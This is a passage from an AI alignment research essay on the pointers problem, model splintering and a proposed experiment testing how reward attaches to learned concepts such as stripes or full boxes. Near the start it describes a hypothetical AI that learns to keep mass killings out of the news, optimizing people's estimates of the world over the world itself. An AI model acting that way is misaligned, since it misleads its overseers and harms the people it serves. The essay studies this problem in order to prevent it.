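An image can show whether a hat is red, but perhaps not whether a person is well. This is a problem because, as Wentworth explains in *The Pointers Problem* (2020), people care about the actual state of the world, including parts they will never see, such as the happiness of a stranger in another country. Their values therefore depend on latent variables, which a mind infers from its observations but doesn't observe directly.

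His example is an AI that learns what people value by asking them to rank pictures of possible worlds. People rank a world low if they notice a mass grave in a news photograph, but may not notice a genocide that the pictures don't show. The AI could conclude that people want mass killings kept out of the news. It would then have learned to optimize people's estimates of the world instead of the world, even though every ranking was sincere.

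However, red is also a property of objects that the agent has to infer from pixels, so the difference between a hat's colour and a stranger's happiness may be one of degree. Researchers could test this with hidden properties, for example by rewarding a simulated agent for choosing a full box over an empty one when both look the same until someone opens them.

This reply deals with visibility but not with Wentworth's main difficulty. A simulator has a variable that records whether the box is full, and the designer can read it, but human concepts belong to people's own models of the world and may match nothing in the world itself. His extreme case is someone who values the happiness of ghosts. He does expect some concepts to carry over between minds. "Tree" describes a pattern that recurs all over the Earth, so even an alien could recognize it. The question for alignment is whether human welfare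 is more like trees or ghosts. According to a comment on *Reward function design*, formal plans for an AI's motivation tend to skip a practical version of this problem, which is finding which variables in a network trained from random weights correspond to a human or a shutdown switch.

Concepts can also break down as a system learns more. In *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), an episode of the AI safety podcast AXRP, Armstrong calls this model splintering and gives the example of the ether, which physicists once believed filled space. After they dropped the concept, some of the earlier physics was still useful, but they had to work out which parts. An AI with a goal about "human welfare" might face a similar problem if new technology produced beings that fit only part of the concept. The experiments don't test this, because "red" and "hat" never change their meaning in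 a simulated room.

Byrnes considers this one of the main weaknesses of his own plan to select a concept and make the agent value it. In *My AGI safety research*, his review of 2025, he worries that the plan fits badly with an AI that continues to learn and extend its concepts. His other approach is to design a reward function based on human social instincts, such as compassion. He worries that these instincts might produce good behaviour only in an agent that thinks at human speed and lives in a human society with some balance of power. He says both approaches have "severe issues" that may or may not have solutions.

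Byrnes and Wentworth have both proposed ways to give a system goals about learned concepts, and both think important parts of the problem remain unsolved. Byrnes is more sceptical about reward than Wentworth. In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), he expects the problem to get worse with future reinforcement learning agents, because programmers write reward functions in code, not in natural language.

### An experiment on attaching a goal

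A direct test of step 3 would teach an agent a concept, such as "striped", without reward, and then attach a goal to it using a few examples that also fit a substitute, such as "hat". The test would then present stripes and hats separately to see which one the agent pursues. Stripes are a demanding choice because Lampinen's agents rarely used texture unless explanations drew attention to it.

The network learns to predict whether each image in recorded walks through simulated rooms contains something striped. Stripes appear on many shapes, and hats appear with many textures. Other networks learn from the same recordings to predict hats, both properties, or only the number of objects in view, so all the networks get the same amount of visual training. A linear probe then checks what each network has learned.

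The agents learn to move by being rewarded for walking to a plain grey post. The post shouldn't resemble anything in the later test, because the agents might keep a preference for it.

The agents earn a reward for going to a striped hat, with a plain chair as the distractor. This reward fits both "striped" and "hat" as goals. The agents receive no words, so any preference they learn must be in their weights. Because the vision network stays fixed, training can link the reward to concepts the network already represents but can't add new ones.

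**Separating the properties.** Without further training, the agents choose between a striped chair and a plain hat. These are the predictions for two simple hypotheses, assuming that hats are naturally the easier cue:

| What the network learned to predict | If existing concepts attract the goal | If only the easier cue matters |
|---|---|---|
| Number of objects | Plain hat | Plain hat |
| Stripes | Striped chair | Plain hat |
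| Hats | Plain hat | Plain hat |
| Both | Uncertain | Plain hat |

The second row matters most. Its result may depend on this choice of cues. Repeating the experiment with a striped hat as the goal but a different pair of properties, or with a texture that is easier to see than the shape, would show whether it does.

Brown and Young's model gives a way to quantify the effect. If two features start with no value and don't influence each other, training on an object that has both gives the first feature this share of the value:

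s₁² / (s₁² + s₂²)

Here s₁ and s₂ measure how readily each feature gains value. If stripes have a strength of 1 and hats a strength of 2, stripes get 1/5 of the value, and the agent should prefer the plain hat. If learning to predict stripes raised their strength to 3, they would get 9/13, or about 69%, and the preference would reverse. The experiment would measure whether learning a concept without reward raises its strength at all.

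The experiment needs many agents because random starting weights can change what an agent prefers. If every agent had a firm preference and the groups were close to evenly split, a comparison between two groups of 100 would have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, and a comparison between two groups of 400 would have a margin of about 7. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained more than 1,000 agents in a small maze, so training this many is feasible in a simple environment.

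Researchers could then add episodes in which only the striped object earns a reward, and count how many it takes before nearly all agents choose the striped chair. If agents that already know about stripes need far fewer of these episodes than agents that don't, then existing concepts help agents learn the intended goal from less reward, even when those concepts don't resolve the ambiguity on their own.

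Other researchers could test Herd's alternative by finding the direction in the network that represents stripes and setting the critic to value it, instead of rewarding striped hats. Hill's agent would need changes first, because its policy chooses the actions and its critic only helps train the policy. The experiment would need either an agent that uses its critic to compare plans or an extra stage that trains the policy on the edited critic's values.

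Earlier experiments cover parts of this design. The "dax" experiment showed that the words an agent already knows can affect how it interprets an ambiguous one, but the agent had learned those words through reward too. *CoinRun* (2023) describes an agent, ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation), that trained on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. It then continued to learn in the test levels without reward information, and it generalized to the correct goal. ACE had access to the new levels before it settled on a goal, whereas the proposed experiment tests whether knowing a concept beforehand is enough.

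A version with boxes would bring the test closer to Wentworth's problem. The network would first learn to predict whether a box is full, using clues such as how it moves when pushed. The agent would then earn rewards for choosing full boxes, all with green labels, over empty boxes without labels. In the test, it would choose between a full box without a label and an empty box with one. If it took the empty box even though a probe showed that the network represented it as empty, it would have learned the concept of a full box but made the green label its goal.
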